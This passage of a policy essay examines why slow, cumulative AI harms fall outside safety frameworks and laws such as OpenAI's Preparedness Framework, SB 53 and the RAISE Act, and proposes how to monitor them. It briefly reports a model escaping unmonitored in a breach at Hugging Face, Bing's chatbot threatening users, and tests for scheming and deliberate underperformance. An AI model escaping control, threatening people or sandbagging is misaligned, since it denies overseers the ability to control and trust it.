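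The deaths had been a focusing event only for the danger to factory workers. Once manufacturers handled the additive more carefully, the alarm faded, while the slow harm to everyone else grew as people bought more cars.

The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies far above natural levels. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first rules to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that car makers needed to reduce smog, so new cars would have needed unleaded fuel even without the health concerns. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower scores on intelligence tests. A national health survey found that the average American's blood lead had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980,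 as refiners used less lead. The EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90% from the start of 1986, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after the conference.

The blood survey did what committees had failed to do for half a century. It gave the harm a number, and it showed that number falling as lead use fell. (The same survey could not have shown in 1925 that lead was harmful, because nobody had measurements from before the fuel went on sale.)

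### Why governments moved faster on ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production worldwide, in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic loss.

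The treaty to protect the ozone layer came 13 years after the prediction that CFCs would damage it, while the first federal rules on lead in petrol came 48 years after Henderson's warning. A common explanation for the faster action on ozone, that only a small number of companies made CFCs, is incomplete because very few companies made the lead additive too, and people already knew that lead was poisonous.

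A bigger difference was that university and government scientists independently tested Molina and Rowland's theory, while the lead industry had paid for most of the research on its own product. The British team could recognise the loss because their Antarctic station had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Ozone loss also threatened to cause more skin cancer, which people already feared, and they could easily stop using spray cans. By the time of the treaty, substitutes for CFCs in other uses were expected soon. The term "ozone hole" helped people picture the slow damage, but it came seven years after the spray-can ban.

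Slow harms from AI lack most of the features that made ozone depletion easier to act on. Many things affect public trust, so scientists cannot trace a change in it to one main cause, as they did with ozone loss. Companies hold most of the records of how people use chatbots. Replacing an assistant that people use for work, study and companionship would also be much harder than replacing a spray can. The most practical lesson from ozone is to start independent measurements before anybody needs them.

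### How much proof to demand

The 1926 committee looked for clear evidence of poisoning and found none. That was a sensible way to judge a finished experiment, but it works poorly for a poison that acts slowly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI policy risks the same mistake. It objects to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample of the harms, not to using evidence, because some harms are much easier to study than others. For example, developers can fairly easily stop a language model from insulting an ethnic group and check that it has stopped, but subtler bias in how the model describes people often remains and is harder to detect.

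Companies also decide what outsiders see. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. California has accused OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). When regulation requires strict proof, disclosing less reduces the regulation a company faces.

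Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay action. They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

There is a serious case for waiting. The proposal left room for government action but asked for strong evidence before "highly committal policy", meaning rules that would be costly or hard to reverse. Early evidence is often misleading. A hospital that had banned AI from colonoscopies after the Polish study would have given up a useful tool for fear of a large loss of skill, which the later Norwegian study did not find. If interest rates explain most of the shortfall in young people's jobs, a tax on AI would not bring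 the jobs back. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to establish first what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems, which any official who has to pay for a remedy would also want to know.

Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while *process* regulation governs how they go about it, such as by requiring them to assess risks, register large models and report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They quote a history of ozone depletion in which a prediction prompted people to look for the damage.

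The distinction is convincing, but most of the 15 proposals from Casper and colleagues would do more for catastrophic risks than for slow harms. A register of large models, for example, would not track loneliness or young people's jobs. The proposal most relevant to slow harms would make developers report regularly on how people use their systems and with what effects. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues assessed in February 2025, only the European Union had such a rule. They also treat the burden of paperwork as negligible, although it might be significant for a small company or an understaffed regulator.

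### When less attention is reasonable

Politicians may be right to spend less time on a harm that is uncertain or easy to undo. In an invented example, a slow harm has a 20% chance of being real and would do $60 million of damage a year if it is. A rule that prevents it completely costs $10 million a year. A five-year study that would establish with certainty whether the harm is real costs $1 million a year. The table shows the expected cost of each choice over 20 years.

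| Choice | If the damage stops once the rule begins | If the damage becomes permanent within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the rule now | $200 million | $200 million |
| Study first, then act if the harm is real | $95 million | $245 million |
| Ignore the harm | $240 million | $240 million |

When people can reverse a harm later, uncertainty about it is a good reason to regulate less but a poor reason to study it less. The best choice is to wait while somebody studies the harm, and the worst is to ignore it. Even if the study missed a real harm half the time, the expected cost would be only $170 million, still less than for either of the other two choices. The study is worth paying for unless the harm has less than about a 0.7% chance of being real.

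If the damage becomes permanent within five years, the study's results come too late to help. The rule is then the best choice, even though the harm is probably not real.

Some slow harms, such as poorer learning with an AI tutor, belong in the first column. Gradual disempowerment would probably belong in the second, because citizens who had lost their influence over the state would struggle to regain it. Nobody knows which column public trust belongs in. The university could study that first, because the official could use the answer to judge whether there is time for the other nine years of research.

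## How safety rules and legal thresholds leave slow harms out

Rules could make AI companies look for slow harms early, which would help if politicians tend to notice them late. Since 2023, companies and legislatures have written several sets of rules for the most powerful models. Most of these rules define the harms they cover and don't require companies to test for any others. The definitions therefore determine many priorities before anyone compares the harms.

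### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually explicit definitions. It is the company's frontier safety framework, and OpenAI uses it to decide which abilities of its models to track most closely. OpenAI tests for these abilities before releasing a model. If a model passes a threshold called "High", the company must have safeguards in place before release, and if it passes "Critical", during development too. An ability qualifies for tracking only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

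1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests of a model can closely track its potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
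5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

The fifth criterion contains an "or", so a harm that takes thirty years can pass if nobody can undo it, and gradual disempowerment might qualify. The second criterion is a bigger obstacle for slow harms. OpenAI can test whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps in making a pathogen, but no test before release can show whether people will trust the news less in ten years, because that depends on what millions of them do with this model and its competitors.

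Slow harms can also fail the fourth criterion, that the outcome be new, because AI often speeds up something that was already happening. Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome can still count as new if its scale or cost is new, but someone would then have to show how much of the change was due to AI. That has proved hard even for changes in young people's jobs.

OpenAI can track an ability even if it does harm only indirectly. It tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI research could leave OpenAI's oversight too weak to catch new dangers. One could similarly argue for tracking AI's ability to weaken the press or the courts, since that would leave a society less able to deal with other dangers. That ability would still have to meet OpenAI's requirement for a test.

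### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates that version to December 2023. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, explaining that the risks did not fit the criteria and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It did not specify which criterion persuasion had failed to meet.

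The point about society is partly right. OpenAI cannot control what spreads on another company's platform, and a model that refuses to write propaganda achieves little if a rival's model will write it. OpenAI also kept working on the problem elsewhere, including by supporting state bills on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations (organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion).

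But pandemics need solutions at a societal level too. OpenAI still tests its models for the most dangerous biological abilities, even though its list of responses to them includes better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Harms that need help from the rest of society call for more than testing models, but that is a weak reason to stop testing.

OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "research category". The 2025 framework introduced these categories for abilities that do not meet its criteria but could contribute to severe harm, and that OpenAI wants to understand better. They include nuclear weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests. As it stands, the framework has no threshold that a model would reach just by being far more persuasive than any human, although OpenAI's other policies might still restrict how people used it.

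### A rewrite prompted by cyberattacks

OpenAI has since decided the framework is out of date, for reasons unrelated to slow harms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it.

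The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power each monitored job needs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI halts a job if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A danger within the framework can evidently receive a lot of money and attention.

The April 2025 criteria still seem to be in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, reports that the new model met the Critical threshold under the existing framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that month, describes a framework OpenAI was still developing for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised around containing models, monitoring them, and preventing misuse and misalignment.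 Nothing in these plans suggests that persuasion is about to return.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

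The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, sets out the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

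- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but lowering them further would bring in hardly any slow harms. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to take $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners. The $2 billion loss is twice the threshold, but it comes from 100,000 separate incidents, and people are directing the calls. If an AI agent ran the whole scam on its own, it would be a kind of theft the law lists, and a court might treat the campaign as one incident. A loss of public trust could not qualify at any dollar threshold.

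In the toy model of damage and repair, AI adds only 4 units of damage a year. A law that covered only single events of 5 units or more would therefore never apply, even in the society that collapses.

The definition leaves out some sudden harms too. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not qualify because of its market losses alone, however large. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

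The definition affects what the state will learn. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature a yearly summary of these reports, which will cover dangerous incidents but not AI's effect on young people's jobs. The state's technology department must also recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. No agency has to regularly review which harms count as catastrophic, though the legislature can change that definition at any time.

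The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of harm as California's law: more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version she signed in December 2025 covered harms with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Halving the death threshold makes the law stricter about disasters but still leaves out slow harms. The state's financial regulator can now write detailed rules, but it will presumably have to keep to that definition.

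### Europe's longer list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. It names four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also asks developers to consider wider risks to society. A developer could therefore treat declining public trust as a risk it has to assess, but much depends on how seriously each company takes this request.

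OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the Code and California's law. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including interference in elections and campaigns to undermine democracy. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is so new, but most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, and it still included them. OpenAI had already listed persuasion in its framework in 2023, so it had been working on the subject for over two years.

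OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release. This is reasonable for an influence operation, which someone has planned and which investigators may recognise from how a group of accounts behaves. But trust can also fall because thousands of unconnected people make fakes for fun or money, and companion chatbots could weaken friendships without anyone intending it. Neither harm fits easily under "strategic distortion", and job loss does not fit at all.

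When OpenAI published the new document for regulators, it stated that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). That framework, which OpenAI wrote for its own use, leaves out manipulation, although the new document includes it.

Google DeepMind has gone a little further by covering manipulation as well as misalignment in its updated Frontier Safety Framework, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The Index's reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and risk tiers. They praised its outside audits and its tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research, but none of the strengths they singled out concerns gradual damage to society. One reviewer criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities"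 and companies' failure to discuss how they choose which risks to cover. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework.

### Three harms put through the tests

The table applies these definitions to a pathogen made with AI's help, a decade of declining trust in news, and a gradual loss of entry-level jobs. The entries follow a plain reading of the texts, and a lawyer might dispute some of them.

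| Test | Pathogen | Trust in news | Entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable by testing a model | Yes | No | Partly; tests show what AI can do, not whom firms hire |
| Severe | Yes | Unclear; nobody has an agreed price for trust | Possibly, over many years |
| Net new | Yes, if a novice could not have made it in 2021 | Only if the scale is new | Only if the scale is new |
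| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Not instantaneous; perhaps irremediable | Probably neither |
| **SB 53:** over 50 people or $1 billion in property | Yes | No | Probably not; wages are not property in the usual sense |
| Single incident | Yes | No | No |
| Listed kind of conduct | Yes | No | No |
| **EU Code:** named risk | Yes | Only if somebody runs a campaign | No |

Only the pathogen passes every test. The harms to jobs and trust fail for somewhat different reasons, so no single amendment would cover both. If 500,000 young people each lost $40,000 a year for ten years, the total loss of $200 billion would meet OpenAI's threshold for severity. The harm would still fail at least one of the company's other criteria. A law that counted lost income and dropped the single-incident rule would come much closer to covering the harm to jobs. It still wouldn't cover the harm to trust, because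 people would first need to agree on an indicator for it.

The $200 billion figure is invented, but it shows that failing these tests is poor evidence that a harm is small. An official who ranked harms by whether safety frameworks include them would be ranking them partly by how easily a company can test for them.

### The case for narrow rules

The best reason to write rules this way is that people can enforce them. A court can count 51 injured people and ask what the model did. If a law forbade AI companies to reduce trust in the news, nobody could work out which company had broken it or how to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's similar complaint that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

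Narrow bills are also easier to pass. Even after the 2024 veto, SB 53's supporters had to give up independent audits and accept a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A bill that also covered jobs and public trust would probably have faced more opposition, and it may not have passed.

OpenAI adds that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles lesser risks in other ways. A safety team that had to assess every possible effect of a model on society might well do all its assessments badly, including the tests for pathogens.

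These are strong reasons to keep slow harms out of decisions about whether to release a model, but weaker reasons to leave them out of reports. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators could add the usage reports that Casper and colleagues proposed without making a company liable for every change in its users' friendships.

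Defenders can also reply that other laws cover other harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. The companies also have wider interests. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), for example, has headings for youth safety, AI literacy, deepfakes and help for workers whose jobs change.

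This reply is largely right for present harms but less so for slow ones. A law against discrimination can help a young applicant whom hiring software rejects because of her race, but not one who finds no vacancy because firms have stopped hiring juniors. A company's policy agenda describes what it would like governments to do and creates no duty for the company.

The European Union's AI Act should be the best example of a law that covers slow harms as well as catastrophic ones, because it combines rules for the most powerful models with separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus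 on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The same amendment banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. European legislators can therefore act quickly on a present harm, at least when it has obvious victims and few defenders. They also delayed protection against the kind of error that ruined thousands of Dutch families. An official who plans to leave a harm to other laws should check when those laws take effect.

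Safety frameworks and SB 53 also push developers to spend their own money on assessing catastrophic risks, while nobody makes them pay to measure public trust. An extra million from the official may therefore achieve more if spent on measuring trust than on testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, provided the university has a study worth funding. This argument does not apply to spending on hospitals or vaccine stockpiles, which AI companies have no duty to provide.

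### What the company grades measure

The AI Safety Index is one of the few assessments that cover both present harms and existential risk. Seven outside experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The grades therefore do not account for the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
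| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms, even though the rules concentrate on catastrophe. The two grades measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that companies neglect extinction in favour of present harms. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of standard safety tests, which some reviewers considered a check of "basic functionality". The existential safety grade is based mostly on plans and research for controlling AI that could match or surpass people. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling such AI.

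Comparing companies within a column is safer. Reviewers marked xAI down for reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children on a large scale and undressed people in photographs. They criticised Meta's record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. They also marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, although both did better than Meta overall.

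A company may also fail to keep to its framework. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to certain limits, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. If companies retreat from commitments on the dangers they take most seriously, adding loneliness or public trust to their frameworks might change little unless outsiders could check the result.

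The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies separately on slow harms. It acknowledges that its score for current harms probably understates the real harm, because the score relies on standard tests and documented incidents. It misses effects such as the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves, changes to education, and the concentration of power. The institute plans to cover more of these in later editions. For now, a company whose products made millions of users lonelier could still raise its grade from a C to an A, as long as its models passed the tests and nobody reported an incident.

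## Keeping slow harms under review

Few AI companies or regulators look for slow harms, so an official worried about them has to arrange for somebody to look, without assuming the harms are real. Ordinary incident reports are little help. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call such harms "standing conditions" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, because they are always present at a low level. An alarm for such a harm would sound constantly if the harm's existence were enough to trigger it, and never if it required a distinct event. When they tested their own warning system on ten incidents, psychological harm from chatbots triggered it only after they had grouped many minor cases together.

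Their solution comes from finance. Banks accept that some fraud will always happen, record its usual level, and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For the university's study of public trust, a similar procedure would have five steps:

1. **Choose a few indicators.** The university could play genuine recordings to several thousand people each year and count how many call them fake. Each extra indicator would add another chance of a false alarm.
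2. **Record the baseline now, and keep it.** If belief in genuine recordings falls by one point a year, a comparison with the previous year will never show a two-point fall. A comparison with the first year will show it in two years.
3. **Fix the trigger in advance,** before anyone knows which result would be convenient.
4. **Name the person who must respond,** and give them a deadline.
5. **Set a date for dropping the indicator** if it has shown nothing.

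The last step applies only to an indicator that could have detected a change. Mengesha and colleagues allow a result to be called "unclassifiable" when the data are too poor to support a conclusion, and treat it as a reason to collect better data.

### Testing doctors without their AI

The studies in Poland and Norway had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy when they use AI, so colonoscopy is a good example for the review procedure. In a hypothetical health service, 150 experienced doctors use AI in 60,000 colonoscopies a year. Before they had AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients.

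The indicator is how often doctors find one without AI. A computer switches the AI off for one procedure in 20, or 3,000 a year. It picks the patients at random because doctors might choose easy ones. The comparison group is a similar number of experienced doctors at hospitals that will get the AI later. If detection falls at both groups of hospitals, the cause is probably something other than the AI, such as a change in who comes for screening.

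With these numbers, chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The table shows what different triggers would do, assuming the yearly results are independent.

| Fall that triggers a review | False alarm within three years | Chance of catching a real 3-point fall in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 98% |
| 2 points | 7% | 84% |
| 3 points | 0.4% | 50% |

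A two-point trigger is a reasonable compromise, and a fall as large as the Polish one would almost certainly set it off. The service's head of endoscopy would then have 30 days to publish the result and order a second sample of 3,000. If the second sample also showed a fall of two points or more, every doctor would do one procedure in five without AI for six months. Requiring the second sample cuts the chance of a needless response to about one in 2,000 in any year, but it lowers the chance of acting on a real three-point loss in the first year from 84% to 71%.

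Errors in either direction harm patients. Suppose AI helps these doctors find a growth in one more patient per hundred. The Norwegian study found no such gain for experienced doctors, so this may overstate the benefit. A false alarm that led to six months of practice would mean 4,500 more procedures done without AI, and doctors would overlook a growth in about 45 more patients.

If doctors lose skill and nobody notices, most of the harm comes when the AI stops working. If a cyberattack shut it down for three months, doctors who had lost three points of skill would overlook growths in 450 patients they would once have diagnosed. With a one-in-ten chance of such a shutdown each year, that averages 45 patients a year until someone notices the loss. A false alarm therefore does about as much harm as one year of undetected loss.

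The test also does harm, because switching off the AI for 3,000 patients means overlooking a growth in about 30 of them each year, or 90 over three years. A loss that nobody noticed for ten years would mean 450 such cases. On these figures, a three-year test is worthwhile if the chance of a real loss is above roughly one in five. A health service that finds the Norwegian study reassuring might put the chance lower, and should then test fewer patients or none. The figures leave out growths that the AI misses but an alert doctor would catch, and including them would strengthen the case for testing. If three years pass without a two-point fall, the service should stop testing, and start again only if it buys a very different system.

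### Who would watch, and with whose data

Kasirzadeh proposed central, international control for the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of oversight bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole system. For example, a medical regulator might track doctors' skills and a media regulator might track trust in the news. Existing regulators would presumably control the data and pay for the work, so this monitoring would compete with their other duties. She left open how to set the thresholds.

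Paz (2025) went further in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, proposing complexity-based regulation in which every AI rule is provisional and includes a way to revise or withdraw it from the start. Regulators would judge each rule by its results, such as who gets hired or how many companies survive in a market, and would need data covering many years. In the paper's main example, a law requires bias audits for "high-risk" hiring software, and a firm splits its system into several smaller tools that each fall below the threshold. Each tool complies with the law, but the tools still discriminate when used together.

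Paz offered this as an illustration, not a documented case. It is still a good argument for measuring outcomes, because counting who got the jobs would reveal what the audits missed. Regulators would control the process and taxpayers would fund it. But companies cannot plan around rules that may change every year, and small firms would probably cope worst.

Both proposals depend on information that AI companies hold. Gomez and colleagues pointed out that developers see most warning signs first and have the least incentive to report them. Some developers do publish figures. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show possible signs of mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that the AI distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions.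 It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

The companies measured different things, so nobody can add these results together or compare them, and each result is a snapshot. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on categories of harm first, then monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances, because otherwise each company in effect chooses its own baseline.

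Outside checks need independent funding as well as data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. It lists remedies including a common fund for audits and a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation.

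*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) proposes that companies share anonymised reports of psychological harm with independent researchers and health authorities. The reports would include borderline cases, which might give early warning. Until companies agree to this or a law makes them, researchers have to find other ways to get conversations:

- For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. OpenAI's consent was unnecessary.
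- *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses conversations that a commercial data firm had paid volunteers to share.
- *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws partly on 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, of which 145 were suitable.
- *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts what people post about AI on social media, as a way to spot new harms that deserve closer study.

People who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't, and people rarely post about a change they haven't noticed. Researchers can use donated conversations and posts to help decide what to measure, but both are poor baselines for a whole population.

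Governments can collect some of the evidence themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed more than 2,000 British adults in 2025 and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Repeating the same questions every year would make that survey a baseline. The institute cannot regulate companies, and ministers control its budget.

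| Source of evidence | Who controls it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that companies publish | The company | The company |
| Shared reports of harm (proposed) | The company, until it hands them over | Not settled |
| Donated or purchased conversations | Users first, then researchers or a data firm | Mostly research funders |
| Government surveys | The government | Taxpayers |

An official who buys AI for hospitals or benefits offices can also make access to usage records a condition of the contract, which gives the supplier a commercial reason to agree. But collecting people's conversations to look for harm can itself become surveillance. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends asking for consent, collecting as little data as possible and deleting it soon. The colonoscopy test needs only the doctor, the date, whether the AI was on, and what the doctor found.

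### What happened to offices for the long term

Several countries have created institutions to protect long-term interests, mostly in the environment or public services. The best-documented example is in Wales, where the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a commissioner who must regularly report on how public bodies could better protect people who are not yet born. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, includes AI in one of his five missions, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

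The office has few powers. The commissioner can investigate a public body, which must cooperate and respond to any recommendations but does not have to follow them. By March 2026 commissioners had used this power only twice, although the previous commissioner, Sophie Howe, said the threat of an investigation had sometimes been enough. The office gets about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

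The main evaluation is *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. It found mixed results after ten years. The auditor general had concluded that the law was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but had not led to system-wide change. Most members of the public who took part in the inquiry didn't know the law existed. Several witnesses said it was hard to show that the law had caused any particular decision. In 2019, for example, the Welsh Government cancelled a motorway that Howe had opposed, but the road was also very expensive.

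Finland gave the job to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee's 17 members prepare parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technologies. It rarely handles bills and cannot block them, so its effect on policy is hard to trace. Its clearest achievement is keeping long-term questions regularly before parliament for over thirty years.

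Hungary's parliament created a much stronger office in 2007, an ombudsman for future generations. The ombudsman could investigate complaints, demand that somebody stop damaging the environment, and go to court if they refused. The office lost its independence at the start of 2012, when a new constitution made the ombudsman a deputy of the general ombudsman. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and two researchers told the Welsh committee that such powers had led to the post's abolition after a single term.

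These cases suggest that an office strong enough to obstruct a government may not last, and that a weaker one may survive but have little effect. Four countries are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary merged its other specialist ombudsmen at the same time, so the office's powers may not be why it was merged. The Welsh committee chose a middle course, asking the next government to consider letting the commissioner challenge decisions in court and having parliament, rather than the government, appoint the commissioner and fund the office.

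The ozone treaty's review schedule is easier to copy. Since 1990, its member governments have had to reassess the limits on harmful gases at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand. The experts report to the governments that can change the limits, on a date known in advance, so a review does not have to wait for a disaster. An official could similarly schedule the colonoscopy test so that its results arrive before hospitals renew their AI contracts.

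### How monitoring goes wrong

People change their behaviour once others judge them by an indicator. A doctor scored on the share of patients found to have at least one growth has little reason to keep looking after finding the first. The health service can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by also counting all the growths found and checking which patients later develop cancer. It should also keep the results out of decisions about pay, since doctors who fear a bad score may concentrate unusually hard whenever the AI is off and so hide a real loss of skill.

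Reports also go unread. The association of Welsh councils told the committee that public bodies were meeting their reporting requirements but that people often ignored the reports. Requiring a named person to reply in public by a deadline makes a report harder to ignore, though that person can still reply with platitudes. Asking for a specific decision, such as whether to renew a contract, makes an empty reply less likely.

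Monitoring can also take the place of action. One Welsh council complained that preparing an assessment and a plan took nearly half of each five-year cycle and distracted it from the problems. Walker opposed continual revision of Wales's national indicators because people who keep "moving the goalposts" cannot tell whether anything has improved. A small number of fixed indicators would address both complaints. A minister may also commission a study to avoid a decision, which is harder if the trigger and response are already set. Where damage would become permanent before anyone could measure it, the official should instead pay for protection at the start.

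The hardest objection concerns consent. Nobody elected the commissioner, and the people he is supposed to protect cannot vote or correct him if he misjudges what they would want. Present voters may reasonably prefer to spend the money on hospitals. An elected parliament can partly answer this objection by appointing the commissioner for a fixed term and limiting the role to advice and investigation. Similarly, a trigger should only require a minister to explain in parliament what the government will do, so that voters who dislike the answer can remove the minister.
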